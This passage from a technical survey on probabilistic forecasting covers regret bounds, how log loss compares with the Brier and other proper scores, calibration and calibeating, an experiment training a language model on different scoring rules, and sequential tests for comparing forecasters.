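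The improvement comes from splitting probability unevenly. Suppose the possible divisions put either no input or a single input in the second group. While the second group was empty, the earlier construction gave equal probability to leaving it empty and to adding the current input. The case where it stays empty for 100 rounds therefore had probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a loss of 69.3 nats. Wu and Szpankowski weight each branch by how many ways the class can still vary around it. In this example, the branch that leaves the group empty gets probability (t + 1)/(t + 3) in round t, and the loss for the same case is 7.5 nats.

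The method doesn't extend to sigmoids. Wu and Szpankowski construct a very simple family of sigmoid experts for which the logarithm of the size of any finite list accurate to 1/n must be of order (ln n)². This rules out one way to prove a bound of d ln n, but it doesn't rule out the bound. They leave open whether logarithmic regret that depends only on d and n is possible for logistic regression with unlimited weights and random inputs from an unknown distribution.

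### Forecasts that depend on every past input

All the bounds above grow with the number of weights, d, so they are no use if d grows with the number of rounds. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin each morning to decide whether a patient takes a drug or a placebo, and forecasts whether the patient will have a headache the next day. Every earlier dose may still have some effect, so each needs its own weight, and the effects fade by an unknown amount. Aggarwal studied this kind of problem in August 2026, with a limit rⱼ on the size of the weight for j rounds ago and with regret measured against the true probabilities.

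The section on weight smoothing gave Aggarwal's upper bound, half the sum of ln(1 + nⱼrⱼ²), where nⱼ is the number of rounds in which weight j matters. Aggarwal also proves a lower bound for every learner, which is the same sum multiplied by about 0.0074 and divided by B² if B is above 1, where B is now a limit on the sum of the rⱼ. When B is fixed, the two bounds therefore have the same order for any pattern of fading, even if the sizes rⱼ do not decrease steadily. For permitted sizes of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on over 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is 0.2 nats and the upper bound is 13.6 nats, so the lower bound gives little information about any particular game of that length. The upper bound is more informative here, because for weights that fade exponentially its ratio to the smallest possible regret approaches 1 as the game gets longer.

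If rⱼ fades more slowly, as 1/j², the regret grows like n^(1/4) instead of a power of ln n. The upper bound is 18 nats for 10,000 rounds and 65 for a million. A simpler strategy would estimate only the weights of the most recent inputs, adding about ln n to the regret for each one. The standard bound for that strategy is larger than the smallest possible regret by a factor of order (ln n)^(3/4), because it includes the full ln n even for weights that are too small to matter much.

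Aggarwal's upper bound comes from a Gaussian mixture, which is hard to compute, as such mixtures usually are. If the learner knows the number of rounds in advance, Online Newton Step achieves the same order of regret in polynomial time, provided it first multiplies the input from j rounds ago by rⱼ. The constant in its regret bound still depends on B, so this works best when the past inputs together can't change the forecast much.

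## Log loss against bounded scores, 2015 to 2026

The regret bounds for logistic regression apply to log loss, but many contests and benchmarks use the Brier score, which is bounded. Work since 2015 shows that forecasts that do well under log loss usually do well under bounded scores too, but the reverse is often not true.

### Forecasters that no rival can beat

Vovk studied this question for infinite sequences of outcomes. He compared forecasters with an ideal one whose total loss exceeds that of any forecasting program by at most a constant, which may depend on the program but not on the number of rounds. Under log loss, the ideal forecaster is essentially a Bayes mixture of all such programs. No one can run it because it would need infinite computing time. A forecaster is optimal for a sequence if its total loss never exceeds the ideal forecaster's by more than a fixed amount.

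Vovk proved that a forecaster who is optimal for a sequence under log loss is also optimal for it under every computable proper mixable loss, including the Brier and spherical scores.

The proof turns any lead over a forecaster under the other loss into a lead under log loss. Suppose Ann says 0.5 and Bob says 0.8. Bob's Brier score is 0.21 lower than Ann's if the event happens and 0.39 higher if it doesn't. If a third forecaster, Carol, says 0.765, her log loss is 0.425 lower than Ann's if the event happens and 0.755 higher if it doesn't. So Carol gains at least twice as much on Ann as Bob does, and loses at most twice as much. A forecast with this property exists for every pair of forecasts because the Brier score is mixable with η = 2. If Carol makes such a forecast every time and Bob beats Ann by M over the whole sequence under the Brier score, Carol beats Ann by at least 2M under log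 loss. Therefore, if no rival can build up an unlimited lead over Ann under log loss, none can do so under the Brier score.

The converse is false. Suppose the event never happens, and the forecast in round t is t^(−0.6) from round 2 onwards. The ideal forecaster's total loss stays bounded under either score, because a very short program can forecast 0 every time.

| Rounds | Latest forecast | Total Brier score | Total log loss (nats) |
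|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0040 | 3.8 | 98.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 4.3 | 627.6 |

When the event doesn't happen, a small forecast p has a Brier score of p² and a log loss of about p. With forecasts of t^(−0.6), the total Brier score is the sum of t^(−1.2), which stays below 4.6 however long the sequence lasts. The total log loss grows without limit, because the sum of t^(−0.6) does. The forecaster is therefore optimal under the Brier score and arbitrarily bad under log loss. The forecaster is also optimal under the spherical score, because its loss for a small p is about p²/2.

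Any exponent above 1/2 and below 1 would work. With t^(−0.51), the total log loss grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, while the total Brier score still converges to about 50.

Vovk also found that a smooth loss is as selective as log loss exactly when p(1 − p)w(p) stays above some fixed positive number for every p, where w is the weight on decision thresholds. The quantity p(1 − p)w(p) also determines the mixability constants. Log loss meets this condition, but the Brier score fails because the quantity falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. MacKay's earthquake score fails only because of forecasts near 1.

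If all forecasts stay between ε and 1 − ε for some fixed ε, the same forecasters are optimal under every smooth proper mixable loss, so the choice of loss matters only for forecasts that approach 0 or 1. With ε = 0.01, the forecaster in the example reaches 0.01 after about 2,150 rounds and stays there. The ideal forecaster, restricted to the same range, also forecasts 0.01, so the gap between them stops growing.

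Even so, log loss and the Brier score agree only loosely. With ε = 0.01, a forecaster's excess over the ideal under log loss can be from 2 to about 50 times the excess under the Brier score, apart from an added constant. With ε = 0.001, the upper factor is about 500.

Vovk recommends log loss for testing prediction algorithms because it is the most selective. But his supporting theorem concerns infinite sequences and leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't determine which score would identify the better of two programs on a thousand test questions.

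### The excess loss of a single forecast

A similar one-way relation holds for one forecast at a time, with explicit constants. Let q be the true probability of the event and p the forecast. The excess log loss is the KL divergence, and the excess Brier score is (p − q)². As p moves away from q, the first changes at the rate (p − q)/(p(1 − p)) and the second at the rate 2(p − q). Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the first rate is always at least twice the second. Both excesses are zero at p = q, so

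KL divergence ≥ 2(p − q)².

By Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes, the expected excess log loss, in nats, is at least twice the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. For example, forecasting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 gives an expected excess log loss of 0.154, which is above 2 × 0.2² = 0.08.

Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function*, proved a bound of this kind for every smooth proper loss that is convex in the probability. The KL divergence is at least 1/C times the excess expected loss under the other loss, for any C above w(1/2)/2. For the Brier score w is 2, so the bound is KL ≥ (p − q)², half of what Pinsker's inequality gives.

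Their proof compares the weights. If a loss is convex, its weight cannot change too quickly from one threshold to the next. Painsky and Wornell show that w(p) is at most w(1/2)/(2(1 − p)) for thresholds above one half and at most w(1/2)/(2p) for those below. Multiplying by p(1 − p) gives

p(1 − p)w(p) ≤ w(1/2)/2.

At every threshold, the loss has at most w(1/2)/2 times the weight that log loss has. The excess is an integral over the thresholds between q and p, so it is also at most w(1/2)/2 times the excess under log loss. This constant must depend on the loss, because doubling a loss doubles its excess.

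This guarantee is useful to a weather office that doesn't know how its readers will judge the forecasts. If the office's log loss is close to the best possible, so is its score under any rule in this class. The drawback, as Painsky and Wornell point out, is that the excess log loss shrinks more slowly as the forecasts improve.

Convexity is necessary for the theorem. The boosting loss isn't convex for forecasts near 1, and no constant multiple of the excess log loss bounds its excess. If the true probability is 0.5 and the forecast is one in a million, the excess boosting loss is 998 and the excess log loss is 6.2. The 2018 paper nevertheless lists a constant of 2 for the boosting loss. The zero-one score isn't smooth, but by Pinsker's inequality its excess is still at most the square root of twice the KL divergence. If the true probability is 0.4 and the forecast is just above 0.5, the excess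 is 0.2 and the limit is 0.2007.

A forecast with a small excess Brier score can have a much larger excess log loss. If the true probability is one in a thousand and the forecast is one in a million, the excess Brier score is about 0.000001 and the excess log loss is about 0.0059, nearly 6,000 times as large.

### One set of forecasts for many scores

These inequalities compare a forecast with the true probability. Regret compares a learner with experts, who may all be wrong, and in that case low regret under log loss does not guarantee low regret under a bounded score. Suppose an event happens in 3,000 of 10,000 rounds, the learner forecasts 0.574 every time, and the only expert forecasts 0.1. The learner's total log loss is about 7 nats lower than the expert's, but its total Brier score is 351 higher.

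A learner who wants low regret under several scores must therefore account for all of them. Chernov and Vovk had shown how to do this for log loss and the Brier score with little extra regret. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) asked what happens when the list of scores is infinite and found three different answers for a fixed set of experts.

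| Scores the learner must satisfy at once | Growth of regret over n rounds |
|---|---|
| A finite list of mixable proper losses | does not grow |
| All mixable proper losses | n^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors |
| All bounded proper losses | at least n/12 |

The regret in the middle row is also inversely proportional to each loss's mixability constant. A single algorithm achieves the regret in both of the first two rows, which doesn't grow with n under log loss and the Brier score and is of order n^(1/3) under every other mixable proper loss.

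The last row needs only two experts, one forecasting the input x and the other x + 1/4. The adversary tosses a fair coin for each outcome and chooses each x to divide the thresholds that have made no mistake so far, as in the earlier example of threshold experts. Some threshold c is then on the correct side of x in every round, and c + 1/4 is on the correct side of x + 1/4.

After the game, the adversary picks a proper loss that puts all its weight on either c or c + 1/4. In either case one expert has lost nothing. A learner who copies the first expert loses nothing if the adversary picks c, but is on the wrong side in about half the rounds if the adversary picks c + 1/4. The learner can't copy both experts, so its regret grows in proportion to n.

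The adversary has so much power because it can choose the scoring rule after seeing the forecasts. The proof also depends on losses that jump at a single threshold. Mixable losses can't jump like this, but they can curve more sharply in some places than in others, and Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the rate n^(1/3) is the best possible.

### Calibration measured by log loss

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days with a forecast of 0.7, and likewise for every other forecast. Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 on 100 days, of which 40 are rainy, and 0.2 on another 100 days, of which 20 are rainy. The 0.2 forecasts are calibrated, but the 0.7 forecasts are not. Replacing every 0.7 with 0.4 would have reduced the total log loss by 100 × KL(0.4 ‖ 0.7), or about 19.2 nats, and the total Brier score by 9.

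Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, measure calibration with the KL-calibration error. For each forecast value, they multiply the number of rounds in which the forecaster used it by its KL divergence from the frequency of the event in those rounds, then add up the results.

KL calibration error equals the swap regret under log loss. Swap regret is how much a forecaster could have reduced the total loss, with hindsight, by replacing every forecast of 0.7 with one number, every forecast of 0.2 with another, and so on. Because log loss is proper, the best replacement for each forecast value is the observed frequency in the rounds where it was used, and the average reduction in loss over those rounds is the KL divergence between the observed frequency and the forecast. Ordinary regret against constant forecasts allows only one replacement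 for all rounds, so it can't exceed the swap regret.

No forecaster can keep swap regret low against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The adversary can make the event happen whenever the forecast is at most one half, and prevent it otherwise. The forecaster then loses at least 0.69 nats a round. Because the event's frequency is 0 or 1 for every forecast value, replacing each value with that frequency would eliminate the loss. Luo and colleagues therefore let the forecaster draw each forecast at random, and the adversary must choose the outcome without seeing the draw.

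They prove that an algorithm exists that keeps the expected KL-calibration error to order n^(1/3)(ln n)^(5/3), but they don't construct it. For a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 80, nearly as large as the n^(1/3) factor of 100. They do give an explicit algorithm, with a bound of order n^(1/3)(ln n)^(2/3), for a "pseudo" version of the error, which uses the probabilities with which the algorithm draws its forecasts instead of the forecasts it draws.

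A rough calculation explains the exponent. If the forecaster uses only K different values, rounding to the nearest one adds a loss of order 1/K² per round, or n/K² over n rounds. Learning the right frequency adds a loss of order ln n for each value, or K ln n for all K values. Ignoring logarithms, the two losses are about equal when K is near n^(1/3), and their total is then also of order n^(1/3).

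For log loss, the allowed forecast values must be closer together near 0 and 1 than near 0.5. If they are 0.01 apart and the true frequency is 0.001, a forecast of 0.01 adds 0.0067 nats per round to the average loss. When the true frequency is 0.505, a forecast of 0.5 adds only 0.00005 nats.

A small KL-calibration error also ensures small swap regret under many bounded proper losses. For a given loss, G(p) denotes the smallest expected loss when the event has probability p. If G has a continuous second derivative, the swap regret under that loss is at most a constant times the KL-calibration error. For other bounded proper losses, Luo and colleagues' bound on swap regret is of order n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

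Two papers from July 2026 find the same exponent in related problems and prove that it can't be lower in those problems. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* studies how to turn another forecaster's predictions into calibrated ones whose squared error is at most ε² worse per round. This takes on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, so the total extra loss is of order n^(1/3). *Fast Rates for Swap-Agnostic Learning of Proper Losses* proves a matching lower bound for squared loss and a fixed class of three hypotheses. Both problems involve more information than the one Luo and colleagues study, so these lower bounds don't automatically apply to KL-calibration.

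### Calibration without loss of skill

Calibration alone is a poor test of a forecaster. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated. One who says 0.75 before each rainy day and 0.25 before each dry day is not calibrated, but is far more useful. The Brier score ranks the second forecaster higher, with a score of 0.0625 against 0.25 for the first.

Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2023) showed how to correct such forecasts as they arrive, by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the example, the forecasts become 1 and 0 after the first day of each kind. Whatever the weather, the corrected forecasts eventually have an average Brier score no higher than the original forecasts' average score minus their calibration error. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating".

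Under log loss the method needs a change because past frequencies can be 0 or 1, and Foster and Hart give a modified version. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) proves that the method extends to any proper loss if we run a separate copy of a low-regret learner for each distinct value of the original forecast. With the add-half rule as the learner and 100 days of alternating rain, the total log loss falls from 28.8 nats to 5.1. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta, 2026) reaches similar guarantees with a different approach.

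Correcting each additional forecast value adds to the loss. For a forecaster who uses eleven values, 100 times each, the correction could add up to 32 nats to the total, so it only helps if the original calibration error is larger than the added loss. If someone gives a different forecast every day, there are no repeated values to learn from unless we round the forecasts first.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, September 2026) examines whether these guarantees carry over from the Brier score to other scores. Calibration carries over to every bounded proper score, but calibeating does not. Foster and Hart construct a sequence of forecasts that calibeats another under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. Their results exclude log loss because it is unbounded. This exclusion is necessary even for calibration, since a forecaster who forecasts a 0% chance of rain on 10,000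 days, one of which is rainy, has an average squared calibration error of 10⁻⁸ and an infinite log loss.

### Training a language model with five scores

Every strictly proper score has the same best report, so with unlimited data and perfect optimisation the choice of training score wouldn't matter. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether it matters in practice.

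They started with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model, and 8,041 yes/no questions about news events from July 2024 to January 2026, such as whether a named candidate would win an election. Each question came with a summary of news published before a cutoff date. They used 7,076 questions for training and kept 965 for testing.

In each training step the model answered each question eight times, and the program scored each answer against the actual outcome. The program then made answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Learning therefore depends on the differences between the scores of answers to the same question. If the event happens, the difference in log loss between answers of 0.02 and 0.10 is about four times the difference between answers of 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Brier score, the first difference is only about three quarters of the second.

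Turtel and colleagues trained one copy of the model with each of five scores, keeping the data, number of steps and other settings the same. Two of the scores come from the beta family, which weights threshold p in proportion to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds and Beta(8,8) on thresholds near one half. The table gives the results on the test questions, with log scores converted to log losses. Calibration error is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency after sorting the forecasts into ten bins. Lower is better in every column.

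| Training score | Log loss (nats) | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 |
| None (base model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 |

A constant forecast of 0.285, the share of test events that happened, would have had a log loss of 0.598 and a Brier score of 0.204. Training on any of the five scores improved on the base model. Log training clearly improved the Brier score, by 0.0207 (95 per cent interval 0.0116 to 0.0304). The difference between log training and Brier training was much smaller, and each model did slightly better on the score it was trained on.

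That pattern comes from a single training run for each score. Turtel and colleagues then repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. The log-trained models averaged a log loss of 0.5126 and a Brier score of 0.1651, against 0.5242 and 0.1662 for the Brier-trained models. Log training was therefore slightly better on average even by the Brier score, although the individual runs overlap on that score. The log losses don't overlap, but the worst log-trained run was only 0.0011 better than the best Brier-trained run. The average calibration error was 0.043 for the log-trained models and 0.066 for the Brier-trained models.

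A more stable difference appeared when a statistical model split the improvement over the base model into bias (forecasts too high or too low on average), noise (random variation) and information (how well the forecasts track the outcomes). Brier-trained models gained more information, while log-trained models had less bias and less noise, and this held in the repeated runs.

Taking the median of five answers to each question reduces noise, and it lowered the log loss of the first experiment's Brier-trained model to 0.5029, just below the log-trained model's 0.5050. For someone who asks each question only once, the log-trained model would be the safer choice.

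Turtel and colleagues conclude that proper scores aren't interchangeable as training rewards and may shape the kinds of errors a model makes. They don't claim that one score is best in general. They used one base model and one set of questions, and didn't tune the settings separately for each score. Average answer length also varied, from 363 tokens (word fragments) with the spherical score to 2,692 with Beta(8,8).

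The experiment also doesn't test the unbounded penalty, because the program clipped all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which capped the log loss at 6.9 nats. Turtel and colleagues note that this punishes overconfident low forecasts less than the unclipped score would. The five scores they compared, including log loss, were therefore all bounded and differed in curvature.

### Scores in benchmarks and tournaments

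Most language-model forecasting benchmarks that score probabilities use the Brier score. One is Prophet Arena, in which models estimate the probabilities of events that people are betting on in prediction markets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena and lists ForecastBench, which compares models with human forecasters, among the benchmarks that rely mainly on the Brier score. Good Judgment Open also uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses a logarithmic score.

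Yang and colleagues argue against accuracy (the zero-one score) because it ignores how confident a forecaster is. They choose the Brier score because it is one of the most popular proper scores, and they do not compare it with log loss.

Prophet Arena adds calibration error and market return. To compute the return, a program stakes one dollar in each market, buying "yes" if the model's probability is above the market price and "no" if it is below. The size of the bet is fixed, so this rule ignores how far the forecast is from the price. Log loss takes the distance into account, since the market's log loss minus the model's is the growth in the bankroll of a Kelly bettor who trusts the model.

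In the results up to October 2025, the best model, GPT-5, had a Brier score of 0.184, and the market prices had 0.187. Each score has a margin of error of 0.006, so the difference is too small to show which was more accurate. GPT-5 had a lower calibration error than the market, 0.042 against 0.069, but it got back only 94 cents for each dollar it staked.

A bounded score is convenient for a benchmark because a program may well answer 0 or 1, and one wrong answer of that kind makes the average log loss infinite. On a test of 965 questions, such a mistake adds 0.0072 nats to the average if forecasts are clipped at 0.001, and 0.0143 if they are clipped at one in a million. Both amounts are larger than the 0.0053 gap between the log-trained and Brier-trained models in the table above. A benchmark that used log loss would have to choose a clipping level, and the choice could change the ranking.

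The Brier score has the opposite weakness, since it barely penalizes a model for giving a rare event far too low a probability. Prophet Arena's results cover 1,367 events with 72,136 markets. An event such as "Who will win the basketball championship?" has a market for every team, and most teams are long shots. If a model gave the eventual champion 0.001 instead of 0.01, its average Brier score over 30 teams would be only 0.0006 worse, while its average log loss, clipped at 0.001 or lower, would be 0.077 worse. For questions about rare events, log loss with a published clipping level would be the better choice.

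### Testing whether one forecaster is better

Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test checks whether the difference between two forecasters' average scores could be due to luck. It treats the average difference as approximately normal and assumes that the pattern of differences stays stable over time. It also requires the number of rounds to be fixed in advance, so it isn't valid for someone who checks the results after every round and stops when they look convincing.

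Choe and Ramdas remove these restrictions. After each round they calculate an interval for the average expected difference in score between two forecasters so far. With 95 per cent probability, all the intervals contain the true values simultaneously. In their comparison of baseball forecasts, the interval for the Brier score excludes zero, in favour of the betting odds, from about 10,000 games onwards.

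Choe and Ramdas treat the forecasters' scores as a gambling game. In each round they subtract the expected difference in scores from the actual difference, and the running total of these deviations always has an expected change of zero. They use this total to build a gambler's bank that starts at 1, never becomes negative and isn't expected to grow. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a bank has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The interval can be wrong only if the bank has reached a large value at some point, so Ville's theorem limits how often the interval is wrong.

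To show that the bank isn't expected to grow, Choe and Ramdas need a limit on how much the scores can differ in a single round. That limit is 1 for the Brier score, but log loss has no limit, so their main theorems don't cover it.

This problem can reverse a comparison between forecasters. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in every round. Ann forecasts exactly that, and Bob forecasts 10⁻⁵⁰. On average, Bob's log loss is 0.0105 nats a round higher than Ann's. But there is a 90 per cent chance that the event never happens in 1,000 rounds, in which case Bob's loss is lower than Ann's by the same 0.0001 nats every round. An analyst who estimated the uncertainty from these observed differences would conclude with complete confidence that Bob was the better forecaster.

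Clipping probabilities at 0.001 restores only a weak limit of 6.9 on the difference in log loss. A method that uses only this limit needs a number of rounds proportional to the square of the ratio of the limit to the true difference. To tell the log-trained language model from the base model, it would need about ten times as many questions under log loss as under the Brier score. Choe and Ramdas's main method also uses the observed variance, which reduces this disadvantage. For unbounded scores, they suggest either intervals that are valid only in the long run or a normalised score.

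Log loss does have a natural test for a different hypothesis, that Ann's forecasts are the true probabilities. Let Bob start with a bank of 1 and bet at Ann's odds by Kelly's rule, so that the logarithm of the bank is Ann's total log loss minus Bob's. If the hypothesis is true and Ann says p while Bob says r, the bank changes in each round by an expected factor of p(r/p) + (1 − p)(1 − r)/(1 − p) = 1, so Ville's theorem applies without any limit on the scores. We can reject the hypothesis at the 5 per cent level if Bob's total is ever lower than Ann's by at least ln 20 = 3.0 nats.

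In the 2019 World Series, the forecast of 1/2 beat the betting odds by 0.647 nats, far too little to reject the odds. The test is also narrower than Choe and Ramdas's. A forecaster whose probabilities are slightly off will eventually fail it against a more accurate rival, even if the difference is too small to matter to anyone using the forecasts.
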